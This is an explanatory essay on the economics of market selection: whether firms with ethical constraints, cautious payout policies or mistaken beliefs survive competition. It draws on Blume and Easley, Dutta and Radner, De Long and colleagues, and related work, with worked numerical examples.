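An owner's ethical rule works in this model like a poorer technology. It rules out only a few methods, and the firm can choose the most profitable of the rest. But the firm eventually vanishes if the forbidden methods would keep being the most profitable, even if not every year. A rule that costs the firm 1% of its revenue one year in ten is enough, although its market share would then take about 2,200 years to fall from 50% to 10%. The firm survives only if, after some date, it would never have chosen the forbidden methods anyway.

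The two firms don't need to compete for the same customers. The result depends on relative rates of return, so in principle a more profitable steel mill can displace a less profitable bakery by bidding up the price of inputs they both use. But Blume and Easley add that if each of two equally patient owners is the only producer of some good, neither can vanish, however badly they run their firms. As a good becomes scarce, customers pay more for it, and the return on making it rises until the firm stops shrinking. A constrained firm with a unique product has this protection as long as others can't copy the product.

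### A market that never settles

The theory so far supports, with qualifications, the first of Friedman's two claims, that less profitable firms disappear. Blume and Easley reject the second, that the market then behaves as the textbook describes.

They first prove that if the reinvestment process comes to rest at a point it would return to after a small disturbance, the outcome is the textbook competitive equilibrium. The proof assumes that everyone is equally patient and that every technology has at least one owner who uses it to maximize profit. The outcome is also Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. But the process may never come to rest, because prices respond to output and profits respond to prices.

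In Blume and Easley's simplest example, two firms buy the same input and make two goods, here called bread and butter. From one unit of input, the bread firm makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and the butter firm makes 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter. Both firms maximize profit, and their owners are equally patient. Customers want the goods together, so a surplus of one is worth little. Blume and Easley measure this with a parameter. When it is −2, a 10% rise in the amount of bread relative to butter lowers the relative price of bread by about 25%.

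The market has a resting point at which the bread firm has 53.6% of the capital. If the firm starts with 50%, bread is a little scarce and its price is high, so the firm earns enough to have 59% of the capital in the next period. There is then too much bread, so its price drops, the firm makes a loss, and its share falls to 47%, which is further from the resting point than where it began. The next shares are 64%, 41% and 72%. The swings keep widening until the firm alternates forever between 79% and 36%. When it has 79%, bread sells for about a twentieth of the price of butter, and when it has 36%, bread costs almost seven times as much as butter.

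Both firms survive because each one's loss exactly cancels its earlier gain. Both maximize profit and waste no inputs. Yet customers are much worse off than they would be at the resting point, because they always have too much of one good and too little of the other. Periods with too much bread are as bad for them as a 27% cut in both goods, and periods with too much butter are as bad as a 15% cut. The owners foresee the prices but still put money into a firm that is about to lose half its capital, because in the model they can't invest anywhere else. The swings would end if investors could foresee them and move money between firms.

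Real markets probably don't behave this way. The swings need firms that can double or halve in a single period, which a bakery with ovens that last fifteen years can't do. They also depend on how strongly the goods are tied together. With weaker ties, the market in the example settles down. As the ties get stronger, the swings repeat every four periods instead of every two, and then become chaotic. The example is best understood as a counterexample to the claim that a market of maximizers must end up where conventional theory predicts. It doesn't show how often such markets end up elsewhere.

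### How efficient firms can lose

Blume and Easley's second example is more troubling for anyone who expects competition to reward efficiency. It has four firms:

| Firm | Bread from one unit of input | Butter from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| Bread specialist | 1 | 0.1 |
| Butter specialist | 0.05 | 1 |
| Third firm | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Fourth firm | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The third and fourth firms are inefficient because the two specialists together can always produce more from the same input. With 100 units of input, the fourth firm makes 30 units of bread and 70 of butter. If the bread specialist used 30 units of that input and the butter specialist used the other 70, they would make 33.5 units of bread and 73 of butter. At the textbook equilibrium, only the specialists operate. But when customers insist strongly enough on having the goods together, both specialists disappear and only the two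 inefficient firms remain.

Suppose, for example, that a unit of input costs $1, and that bread sells for $3 and butter for $0.30 in one year, with the prices swapped the next. A dollar invested in the bread specialist becomes $3.03 in the first year, but each of those dollars becomes $0.60 in the second, which leaves $1.82. Over the two years, a dollar in the butter specialist becomes $1.36, and a dollar in the fourth firm becomes $2.43. Both specialists have a higher average yearly return than the fourth firm, but they grow more slowly. Growth depends on the yearly returns multiplied together, so a very bad year offsets much of the gain from a very good one.

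If the specialists merged and divided their money equally between bread and butter every year, a dollar would become $3.15, and the fourth firm would lose market share instead. Blume and Easley make the same point about their model, in which the inefficient firms would disappear after a merger. Competition between separate owners doesn't divide the money that way. Blume and Easley's simulations also show that Enke's newcomers can fail. When only the two inefficient firms are in business and the swings are large, a newcomer who discovers the bread specialist's method loses everything, even after starting with a third of the economy's capital.

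Blume and Easley note that the result stays the same if the specialists maximize profit and the other two firms do not. A maximizer reliably displaces a non-maximizer only when it does at least as well with the same money in every situation that comes up. Two maximizers that each do better only half of the time may fail to displace it. A constrained firm could benefit from this if its rule keeps it out of a line of business that is very profitable in some years and ruinous in others, but not if the rule costs it the same 3% every year.

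Beker's model shows another way inefficient firms can come to dominate a market. Firms finance themselves from retained earnings and promote their own staff, and young workers accept lower starting pay at a firm they expect to grow, because growth brings promotions. The low pay raises the firm's profit, which it reinvests to grow, so the workers' expectations prove correct. If workers are optimistic enough about the firms with the worse technology, those firms take over the market, although industry profits still fall to zero, as the textbook predicts. Workers' expectations could therefore help or hurt a constrained firm. If job applicants believe that its rule will limit its growth, they will ask for higher starting pay, which widens the return gap beyond what the rule alone would cause.

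Koopmans's 1957 objection looks stronger after these examples. It was a logical objection, and he had no model of a market that fails to settle. He wrote that if economists believe in profit maximization because competition punishes firms that depart from it, they should "postulate that basis itself" and not the maximization, which follows from it only in certain circumstances. In other words, they should model the punishment. Friedman skipped the process and assumed its outcome, which is safe if the process always leads to the same one, but in the four-firm market it doesn't. Anyone comparing the firms' methods would predict that the specialists win, and would be wrong because of how much customers dislike dry bread.

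## Why avoiding bankruptcy differs from maximizing profit

In Blume and Easley's model, a firm can shrink forever without running out of money, but a real firm with good average profits can go bankrupt after a few bad years in a row. Dutta and Radner (1999) model this risk in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and find, contrary to Friedman, that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually, while firms that give up some profit may last forever.

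### Why the profit maximizer fails

Suppose a grain merchant has $500,000 in cash. The business earns $50,000 a year on average, but grain prices swing, so in about one year in three it either loses more than $108,000 or makes more than $208,000. The merchant decides how much to withdraw and when. The cash left in the firm is its only protection against losses, and the firm fails when that cash runs out.

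Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the market rate of interest. They chose this over earnings because the merchant would maximize earnings by never withdrawing anything, which keeps the business going longest but means nobody ever gets any money out. Their result depends on this choice. Nelson and Winter used "profit" to mean earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model would select profit maximizers.

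When cash is low, an extra dollar in the firm is worth more than a dollar in the merchant's pocket, because it might save the business. As the reserve grows, ruin becomes more remote and the extra dollar adds less protection, but the merchant still has to wait for it. At some level, *b*\*, a dollar is worth the same in either place. The most profitable policy is to withdraw nothing while cash is below *b*\* and everything above it. Actuaries know this as de Finetti's problem, and *The W,Z scale functions kit for first passage problems* (2017) gives the formula:

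*b*\* = (*v* ÷ *D*) × ln((*D* + *m*) ÷ (*D* − *m*)), where *D* = √(*m*² + 2*rv*)

Here *m* is average yearly earnings, *v* is their variance and *r* is the discount rate. In units of $50,000, the merchant has *m* = 1 and *v* = 10. At a discount rate of 5%, *b*\* is about 12.5 units, or $623,000.

This ceiling eventually ruins the firm. The firm never has more than $623,000, so a long enough run of losses can always take it to zero. The chance of failure in any one year is small, about 2.5% in this example, but it doesn't shrink as the firm gets older. Dutta and Radner prove that failure is certain and that the average time to failure is finite, including for firms that can choose among safer and riskier lines of business.

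### How a firm can last for ever

A merchant who withdraws less than the business earns on average, and sets no ceiling, has a growing reserve. If *m* now stands for average earnings minus withdrawals, and the firm starts with capital *y*, then

probability of surviving for ever = 1 − exp(−2*my* ÷ *v*)

To see why, we can choose *k* so that exp(−*k* × capital) stays constant on average. For random earnings of this kind, that requires −*km* + *k*²*v*/2 = 0, so *k* = 2*m*/*v*. The quantity starts at exp(−*ky*) and either ends at 1 if the firm runs out of capital or approaches 0 if capital grows without limit. Since its average never changes, its starting value must equal the probability of ruin.

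If the merchant withdraws nothing, then *y* = 10, *m* = 1 and *v* = 10, and the firm has an 86% chance of surviving forever. A firm that survives its early years becomes much safer. Once it has $1 million, its chance of ever failing is below 2%.

But a merchant has to withdraw money to live on. The table compares the profit-maximizing policy with two policies of fixed withdrawals, all with $500,000 in starting capital and a 5% discount rate.

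| | Withdraws everything above $623,000 | Withdraws $45,000 a year | Withdraws $25,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In business after 10 years | 83% | 71% | 82% |
| After 20 years | 64% | 57% | 74% |
| After 50 years | 30% | 41% | 67% |
| After 100 years | 9% | 33% | 64% |
| For ever | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| Present value of withdrawals | $875,000 | $602,000 | $401,000 |

The merchant who takes $45,000 every year is more likely than the profit maximizer to fail within twenty years, because the maximizer stops withdrawing when cash runs low. Over longer periods, the maximizer is more likely to fail. The merchant who takes $25,000 every year has a safe business, but those withdrawals are worth less than the $500,000 the firm started with, so the merchant would have done better to keep the cash and never open.

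### Who pays for the caution

Investors who care only about returns would not fund that last merchant. But Dutta and Radner show that some firms that don't maximize profit can raise money from such investors. They assume investors are indifferent to risk and want only the highest expected return, an assumption that should favour profit maximizers.

Founders' projects differ in quality, and investors have enough money to fund more than the best ones. Suppose the weakest projects that get funded offer withdrawals worth $1 for each dollar invested, while a better founder's project could produce $1.25. That founder can satisfy investors with 80% of what the most profitable policy would pay out. The founder could keep the other 20%, but in Dutta and Radner's example leaves it in the firm. When a profit maximizer would have run out of money, this firm may still have some left. From then on it withdraws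 less than it earns on average, which gives it a chance of surviving. Investors still get the market return, because the money left in the firm comes out of the founder's share.

If anyone could copy the best project instantly and without limit, no founder would have profit to spare, and investors would fund only founders who maximize it. If copying takes any time at all, some founders keep an advantage in the meantime and can get funding without maximizing profit.

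New firms also enter every year. Some of the cautious firms in each year's group survive forever, so they accumulate, while the number of profit maximizers levels off because every one of them eventually fails. After enough time, nearly all existing firms do not maximize profit.

Firms that do not maximize profit can take extremely long to become the majority. Suppose 100 grain merchants open every year, of whom 90 maximize profit and ten withdraw $45,000 a year. After a century, the second group makes up about 12% of all merchants, barely more than its 10% share of newcomers. It needs roughly 1,700 years to become the majority. Counting firms may also give the wrong impression of who controls the market. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which most firms are eventually ones that put survival first, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

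The result depends on some owners caring about survival for its own sake. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) tested whether people do. Each subject controlled an account whose balance moved up or down five times a second, slightly more often up. The subject set a ceiling, received any cash above it as pay, and went bankrupt if the balance reached zero. The round ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. When the most profitable ceiling also gave a high chance of survival, subjects moved decisively towards it. When profit and survival conflicted, they persistently kept too much cash in the account to maximize profit.

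Fear of risk doesn't explain this. Oprea's supplement to the paper shows that the typical subject could have earned more, and with less variation, by lowering the ceiling. Only cash left in the account could be lost, so someone who cared only about safe earnings would have withdrawn everything at the start and gone bankrupt on purpose. The subjects seem to have treated staying in business as a success in itself, even though bankruptcy cost them nothing they had already earned. Owners who have spent years building a firm probably care even more about keeping it in business.

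### What bankruptcy has to mean

Dutta and Radner admit that their model gives no reason for investors to let a profitable business fail, which is a serious gap. When the grain merchant runs out of cash, the business is as good as it ever was. With $623,000 of new money it would be worth $1 million again, so closing would be the better choice only if lawyers' fees and other costs of raising the money exceeded $377,000, or about 60% of the sum raised. Most fundraising costs less than that. A profit maximizer whose backers know that the business is sound should therefore survive many runs of bad luck.

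Later models let owners choose whether to add money to the firm. *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments* (2026) takes this approach and calls certain ruin a "well-known drawback" of the classical model. *A new perspective on the Løkka-Zervos dichotomy for absolutely continuous dividend strategies* (2026) describes a solution built from two simpler plans, in which owners either never add money or always add just enough at the last moment to prevent ruin. A firm whose owners always add money can maximize profit and never fail.

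Dutta and Radner have two replies. One is that raising money may cost more after each crisis, until the owners give up. The other is that shareholders may be unable to tell bad luck from bad management, and so dismiss the manager after a certain amount of losses. The second reply seems more realistic, but it turns a result about which firms survive into one about which managers keep their jobs. The profit-maximizing manager is dismissed, and the firm may continue for generations under someone else.

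Companies in some industries can keep operating after their surplus turns negative, so Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu, in *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, distinguish this event, which they call ruin, from bankruptcy, when a company stops doing business. A cautious firm may also attract a takeover if it builds up a lot of idle cash. If the merchant who withdraws $25,000 a year is still in business after a century, the firm will have about $3.5 million on average. Dutta and Radner think the threat of takeover could limit such cash reserves without eliminating them.

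The ceiling also depends on money earning less inside the firm than its owners could get elsewhere. The merchant's reserve earns nothing. If it could sit in bonds that paid the owners' full discount rate, they would lose nothing by leaving it there and would have no reason to set a ceiling. *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model* (2026) needs a similar assumption, because if capital could grow faster than the discount rate, no finite payout policy would be best. Real reserves usually earn some interest, which makes a larger reserve worth keeping.

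Even within the model, the average time to ruin depends heavily on the discount rate and the size of the yearly swings. Starting from $500,000, the profit-maximizing merchant lasts an average of 42 years at a discount rate of 5%. At 10%, the merchant keeps at most $380,000 and lasts 10 years on average, while at 3% the merchant keeps up to $848,000 and lasts 119 years. Halving the yearly swings would help even more, raising the average life at 5% to 211 years.

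A slightly more cautious merchant also lasts much longer. Raising the ceiling from $623,000 to $750,000 lowers the value of the withdrawals by less than 3%, from $875,000 to $852,000, but lengthens the average life from 42 years to 77. With a ceiling of $1 million, the merchant gives up 16% of the value and lasts 226 years on average. Dutta and Radner could not say which policy gives the best chance of survival while still paying investors the market return. *A time of ruin constrained optimal dividend problem* (2016) solves a related problem, in which owners maximize the value of withdrawals subject to a constraint on when ruin occurs. The best policy is again a ceiling, but a higher one.

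A firm with a higher ceiling still fails eventually, so Dutta and Radner's classification puts it with the profit maximizers, though in practice it is far closer to the firms that can last forever. *Stochastic Control of Dividends with a Drawdown Penalty* (2025) remarks that payouts of this kind will hardly ever be seen in the real world. The result is still useful because it shows that survival and profit call for different policies, and that a firm can survive much longer by giving up a little profit. The conclusion that ruin is certain relies too heavily on the assumption that investors abandon good businesses.

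### How much long survival owes to luck

Studying old firms to learn what they did right can mislead, because some may have survived by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Half the pairs finish on the second toss. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand years. An exact calculation gives slightly lower numbers, about 78 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand.

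Nobody in this game has any skill, but a pair that has played for ten years has a 71% chance of playing for another ten, because one player is usually thousands of tosses ahead after the first ten. Similarly, the surviving merchants who had good luck early on now have large reserves.

Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a firm's methods from its surviving a hundred years unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took. He even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than luck alone would produce. Among the grain merchants, a firm's policy does affect its survival, but its age is weak evidence of which policy it followed. If half of the new firms maximize profit and the other half withdraw $45,000 a year, the second group makes up only 58% of the firms that reach age fifty. Similarly, we can't tell whether an ethical rule is affordable from one company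 that kept it for a century or one that failed after ten years.

### When an ethical rule makes a firm safer

Dutta and Radner's surviving firms last because their owners leave money in them, so an ethical rule alone doesn't make a firm survive. A merchant who follows such a rule but withdraws everything above a ceiling will fail as surely as anyone else who does. But the rule changes how much the firm earns and how much its earnings vary, and the survival formula depends on both.

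Suppose a cheap, lawful pesticide treatment would bring the grain merchant an extra $15,000 a year but carry a 1% chance each year of a $1 million recall. Recalls would cost an average of $10,000 a year, so the treatment would add $5,000 to average profit. A merchant who refuses it and withdraws nothing has an 86% chance of surviving forever. A rival who uses it earns more on average but has only an 81% chance of surviving forever, even allowing for the extra profit saved before a recall.

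If the rule costs the same $5,000 a year but prevents no disasters, because it only requires the merchant to pay farmers more, the rival has an 89% chance of surviving forever and the merchant 86%. The difference grows when the owners withdraw money to live on. If both withdraw $45,000 a year, the rival has a 33% chance and the merchant 18%. If both withdraw $50,000, the merchant has nothing left on average and is certain to fail, while the rival still has an 18% chance.

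Dutta and Radner show that a firm which withdraws nothing is most likely to survive when the ratio of average earnings to variance is highest. An ethical rule therefore helps survival if it lowers the variance by a larger percentage than it lowers average earnings, where earnings means what remains after withdrawals. Rare, large losses matter most because the variance depends on the square of each loss. A $2 million recall every two hundred years costs the same on average as a $1 million recall every hundred, but adds twice as much variance. The ratio is only a rough guide to such losses, since the model assumes that earnings move in many small steps. When losses are large and sudden, as they are for an insurer, the simple ceiling is not always the best policy, as *When are dividend barriers optimal?* (2026) proves for some patterns of loss.

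A profit maximizer with no scruples may still follow the safer rule some of the time. In Dutta and Radner's model, a maximizer with almost no cash chooses whatever gives the best ratio of earnings to variance, exactly as if survival were its only goal. It takes more risk as its reserve grows, and when the reserve reaches its ceiling, it chooses the highest average earnings available, however variable they are. A constrained firm therefore differs most from its rivals in good times, when they have enough cash to take more risk.

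The benefit of the rule is also easy to miss, because there is about a 61% chance that fifty years pass without a recall. In that case, the rival makes $65,000 in an average year while the constrained merchant makes $50,000, and the rival can spend the difference on expanding each year.

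## Which investors survive in financial markets

The survival argument has to cover investors as well as firms, because a firm that raises capital lasts only as long as investors can fund it. A grain merchant whose backers add money after every bad year can stay in business indefinitely, provided the backers remain rich enough to pay. If the people who fund a certain kind of firm earn less than other investors, their share of the economy's wealth shrinks, and firms of that kind eventually have to find money elsewhere.

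Friedman thought that market competition eliminates speculators who push prices away from what assets are worth. He argued in 1953 that they can do this only if they buy high and sell low on average, which loses them money. Paul Cootner added in 1964 that investors who forecast better than others "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", which brings prices closer to true values. Blume and Easley note in their 2008 survey of later research, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, that economists believed this long before anyone examined it formally.

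### How mistaken investors can earn more

A noise trader is an investor who trades on mistaken beliefs about asset returns. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that noise traders can earn more on average than investors who make no mistakes. In the paper's model, two assets pay the same dividend forever, say $5 a period. The first asset is safe because anyone can turn $100 into a unit of it, or back again, so it always costs $100. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what people will pay. Each investor buys in one period and has to sell in the next. Sophisticated investors forecast prices correctly on average, while noise traders misjudge the second asset's next price by an amount that changes unpredictably.

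If all investors were sophisticated, both assets would cost $100. But a sophisticated investor who buys the second asset now may have to sell it when noise traders have become pessimistic. The dividend is certain, so noise traders are the only source of risk. This risk leads sophisticated investors to buy less, which lowers the price and raises the dividend yield above 5%. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the asset and earn most of the extra return for bearing the risk they created.

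Suppose half of all investors are noise traders, who overestimate the next price by $2 on average, give or take $1. Suppose also that their optimism and everyone's fear of price swings together produce an average price of $80. In the model each noise trader then holds 1.5 units of the asset on average, and each sophisticated investor 0.5. A unit that costs $80 pays $5, while $80 in the safe asset pays $4, so the noise trader's additional unit brings in an extra $1. Bad timing takes back 25 cents, because noise traders buy most when other noise traders are bidding up the price. They still end up 75 cents ahead. (Investors would have to be absurdly afraid of price swings to produce a discount this large, so the example shows how the effects combine and not how big they are.)

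Noise traders can lose this advantage by being too optimistic. If they overestimate the price by $4 on average, they bid it back up to $100 and the reward disappears. Their bad timing then leaves them 25 cents behind. Pessimistic noise traders earn less too, because the sophisticated investors then hold more of the asset.

De Long and colleagues warned against overinterpreting their result. Noise traders' returns vary more, so they might be almost certain to end up poor, with a tiny chance of becoming very rich. The model also fixes the number of noise traders, so it cannot show whether they die out. In an extension, a few new investors in each period copy whichever strategy recently earned more. With the numbers above, noise traders' share of investors then grows if it is above about 31% and shrinks if it is below. If newcomers also consider the risk behind the returns, noise traders' influence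 always declines. Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) also study survival through imitation, by modelling how investment ideas spread between investors.

### Growing faster by taking more risk

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) found that investors who misjudge how much returns vary can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one.

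The result relies on the difference between average return and growth, which also let Blume and Easley's inefficient bread and butter firms displace efficient ones. Suppose shares return four points a year more than a safe asset, and that their yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 points. A cautious investor who knows this might put a quarter of their wealth in shares. An equally cautious investor who underestimates the variance will put in more:

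| Belief about the variance of share returns | Proportion of wealth in shares | Growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 0.9% a year |
| Half the true figure | 50% | 1.5% a year |
| A quarter of the true figure | 100% | 2.0% a year |
| An eighth of the true figure | 200%, partly with borrowed money | 0% a year |

A moderate mistake brings the investor closer to the portfolio that grows fastest, the one gamblers would choose using the Kelly rule. An investor who doesn't make the mistake accumulates wealth more slowly because they have chosen safety over growth.

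This calculation and the 1991 model both assume that the return on shares doesn't depend on who owns them. Blume and Easley object that the two kinds of investor are therefore not really trading with each other. If noise traders came to own most of the wealth, prices would reflect their mistakes, and the other investors might be able to profit from those mistakes.

De Long and colleagues had also argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if nearly all of them did badly, because a lucky few would get rich enough to offset the others' losses. Blume and Easley tested this with a betting game in which each trader has a separate coin. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time and a winning bet doubles the stake. Informed traders bet 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails. Noise traders think heads comes up 80% of the time, so they bet 80% on heads and 20% on tails. The noise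 traders' average wealth grows by 12% a round, compared with 4% for the informed traders. But after ten rounds with six heads, the expected number, a noise trader has 43 cents for each dollar they started with, while an informed trader has $1.22.

About 6% of the noise traders are still ahead of a typical informed trader after 100 rounds, and fewer than one in a million are after 1,000. Any fixed number of noise traders will therefore end up with almost none of the wealth. De Long and colleagues reached the opposite result by averaging over infinitely many traders before letting the number of rounds grow, so there was always somebody lucky enough to keep the average up.

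The argument about growth holds up better than the one about groups. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models an economy where prices adjust and nobody spends anything until a final date. If traders are cautious enough to hold less of the risky asset than would make their wealth grow fastest, a moderately optimistic trader displaces one whose beliefs are accurate. With a fairly ordinary degree of caution (a risk aversion of 3) and a standard deviation of 15 points in yearly growth, this holds for traders who overestimate growth by up to nine points a year. Pessimists and more extreme optimists lose out. Real investors, however, spend along the way, and their beliefs affect how much they save.

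### Patience minus error

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) allowed for both yearly spending and prices that adjust. They assumed complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, only investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine which of them survive. Alvaro Sandroni had obtained a similar result in 2000.

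Suppose that either A or B happens each year, each with probability 0.5. People can buy a claim that pays $1 if A happens and another that pays $1 if B does. One trader knows the odds, while the other thinks A has a probability of 0.6. Both save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the claims in proportion to their beliefs, which is the best plan for people with logarithmic utility (those who value every 1% increase in consumption equally). The price of the claim on A is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 55 cents if the two are equally rich.

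If A happens, the mistaken trader has 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 times as much as the other. If B happens, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8 times as much. One year of each leaves the ratio at 0.96, so the mistaken trader falls behind by about 2% a year. Relative entropy, which measures how far beliefs are from the truth, gives the exact rate:

distance = sum over all events of (true probability) × ln(true probability ÷ believed probability)

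Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.0204. The distance is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley combine it with the discount factor *β* in a survival index:

survival index = ln *β* − distance of beliefs from the truth

A trader whose index is lower than another's vanishes. With a discount factor of 0.98, the mistaken trader has an index of −0.0202 − 0.0204 = −0.041. A correct trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. The correct trader therefore vanishes, though that trader's share of the wealth takes about 200 years to fall from half to a tenth.

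The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the mistake, assuming logarithmic utility and average luck. The third column also assumes that investors are equally patient.

| Believed probability of A (true value 0.5) | Distance from the truth | Years to fall from 50% to 10% of wealth | Discount factor needed to keep up with a correct rival at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 11,000 | 0.9502 |
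| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 440 | 0.955 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 108 | 0.970 |
| 0.70 | 0.0872 | 25 | impossible |
| 0.90 | 0.5108 | 4 | impossible |

Doubling a small error in an investor's beliefs makes it about four times as costly. Complete markets eliminate investors with wildly wrong beliefs within decades, but hardly affect those who are only slightly wrong.

As with the owners of firms, attitudes to risk don't decide which traders survive, though they affect how fast wealth moves. The proof is much the same, except that a trader with mistaken beliefs falls behind because they give up consumption in events that are more likely than they think.

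Prices depend on which trader accumulates the wealth. If the two traders are equally patient, the price of the claim on A eventually settles at 50 cents, which is correct. If the mistaken trader is patient enough to win, it settles at 60 cents. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this example change by the same formula that a Bayesian statistician uses to revise the probabilities of competing theories. The market price in effect adjusts to the evidence from events, but it cannot settle on a probability more accurate than the belief of the best-informed trader.

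Prices may also never settle. If one trader believes 0.4 and an equally patient one believes 0.6, their indices are equal. Runs of luck shift wealth back and forth between them, and each trader repeatedly comes to own nearly everything. Even traders who are learning the truth can see their share of wealth shrink toward zero. If two traders learn by Bayes' rule and one has an extra unknown quantity to estimate, that trader's wealth relative to the other's keeps falling, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of time. It falls to about a tenth after 100 years and a hundredth after 10,000.

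### When the theorem fails

The theorem needs complete markets because a well-informed trader must be able to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley give an example in which this is impossible. Two equally patient people invest in an asset that will double their money in each period. One knows this, but the other is sure the asset will triple it. The optimist saves 50% more of each dollar because saving looks more rewarding. The asset is the only investment available, so both earn the same return, and the optimist's share of their combined wealth grows. If they start with equal wealth, the correct trader has 40% of the total after one period, 16% after four and less than 3% after nine.

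In a similar example with a less dogmatic optimist, adding a claim that pays in only one of the two cases reverses the outcome. The trader with correct beliefs can then bet against the optimist, who vanishes. Whether a mistaken belief helps or hurts survival also depends on its direction and on how the trader's saving responds to expected returns. The people in the example save more when they expect higher returns, so optimism helps them survive. Optimism would hurt people who save less in that situation because they can reach the same goal with less money.

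Economic growth also affects which traders survive. When total resources grow at a steady rate *g*, the survival index becomes ln *β* − distance − *γg*, where *γ* measures both a person's aversion to risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year. For a trader with a *γ* of 1 who believes that A has a probability of 0.6, the mistake lowers the index by 0.0204 and growth lowers it by 0.02. For an equally patient trader with correct beliefs and a *γ* of 3, growth alone lowers the index by 0.06. The second trader vanishes because they save less, since they expect to be richer later and want to spend some of that money now.

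Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also found that patience, accuracy and risk aversion together determine survival. If all investors have the same preferences, those with mistaken beliefs eventually disappear from the market. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can take over the market. In a 2009 working paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues concluded that the market selection hypothesis holds if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally. Given Yan's result, their conclusion is probably about investors who differ only in their forecasts.

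All these results treat the value of a lifetime's consumption as a sum of separate yearly values, so one number, *γ*, determines both caution and saving. Jaroslav Borovička separated the two in work published in 2020. Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, report that in a 2009 version of this work mistaken investors survived over a realistic range of parameters. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 model by Condie in which investors who are averse to unknown odds vanish if the economy as a whole is risky. If it isn't, they can survive by holding only safe assets, but they have no effect on prices.

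The last exception involves luck. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) studies a market with infinitely many different opinions. In each period, somebody draws a red or white ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn. Unskilled traders each stick to one guess about the chance of red. The proportion of red balls settles at a level that nobody could have predicted, but the guesses cover every value between 0 and 1, so one always turns out to be right. If *γ* is below 1, each unskilled trader expects to win and so saves more, and as a group they displace the skilled traders. Prices still become accurate, because the traders who get rich are the ones who happened to be right. With a *γ* of 0.5, however, the market must run a hundred times as long as it already has for the skilled traders' wealth relative to the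 others to fall to a tenth of its current level.

### Influencing prices with almost no money

Friedman's argument assumes that investors who lose their wealth also lose their influence on prices. Kogan and colleagues showed that such investors can still influence prices. In their simplest example, a share pays a single dividend between zero and $1, with higher amounts more likely. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the share costs half as much as a bond that pays $1 for certain.

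A new trader now arrives who wants 99% of the dividend when it is less than one cent, and just under a cent otherwise. The dividend is that low once in 10,000 times, and the trader needs only about 3% of the market's wealth to pay for this plan. Yet the share's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's. The trader leaves the others almost nothing when the dividend is tiny, so they place a much higher value on a bond that pays even then. If the trader instead wants 99.9% of any dividend below a tenth of a cent, 0.3% of the wealth has the same effect.

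Mistaken beliefs can lead to similar demands. In the full model, a pessimist and a trader with correct beliefs each start with half of a stock that pays a single dividend after 400 years. It grows by 5% a year on average, but the pessimist believes it grows by only 0.5%. After 150 years, the pessimist typically has about 0.1% of the wealth. The stock still offers about three times as much return for its risk as it would without the pessimist, because the pessimist keeps buying protection against disasters that matter greatly to the other trader.

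The effect is this large partly because nobody consumes until the end, so 250 years of disagreement remain. In the complete markets that Blume and Easley studied, where people consume every year, prices come to match the beliefs of the investor who survives. But the example shows that an investor with little wealth does not always have little influence.

### How slowly wealth moves

Even when a market is certain to eliminate mistaken investors, it can take a very long time to do so. Yan calibrated the model for investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate and called the selection process "excessively slow". According to Easley and Yang, such an investor takes hundreds of years to lose half of their share of total wealth.

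The survival index helps explain why selection can be slow. Suppose an investor overestimates the average yearly return on shares by two points, and returns have a standard deviation of 20 points. For normal distributions with the same spread, relative entropy is the squared error divided by twice the variance, which is 0.02² ÷ (2 × 0.2²), or 0.005 here. With complete markets and logarithmic utility, an investor who starts with half of the total wealth would take about 220 years to fall to a quarter of it, if the other investors are equally patient and have correct beliefs. The variability of returns also makes the mistake hard to detect. Even 100 years of data leave the estimated average return uncertain by about two points either way.

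Easley and Yang ran simulations with a different kind of investor, who knows the odds but is loss averse. This investor cares about the performance of shares as well as about consumption, and in the main calibrations a loss on shares matters 2.25 or 3 times as much as an equal gain. The economy grows by 6% or shrinks by 2% each year with equal probability, to match the average and variability of growth in the twentieth century. Both kinds of investor have a discount factor of 0.98, and each kind starts with half of the wealth.

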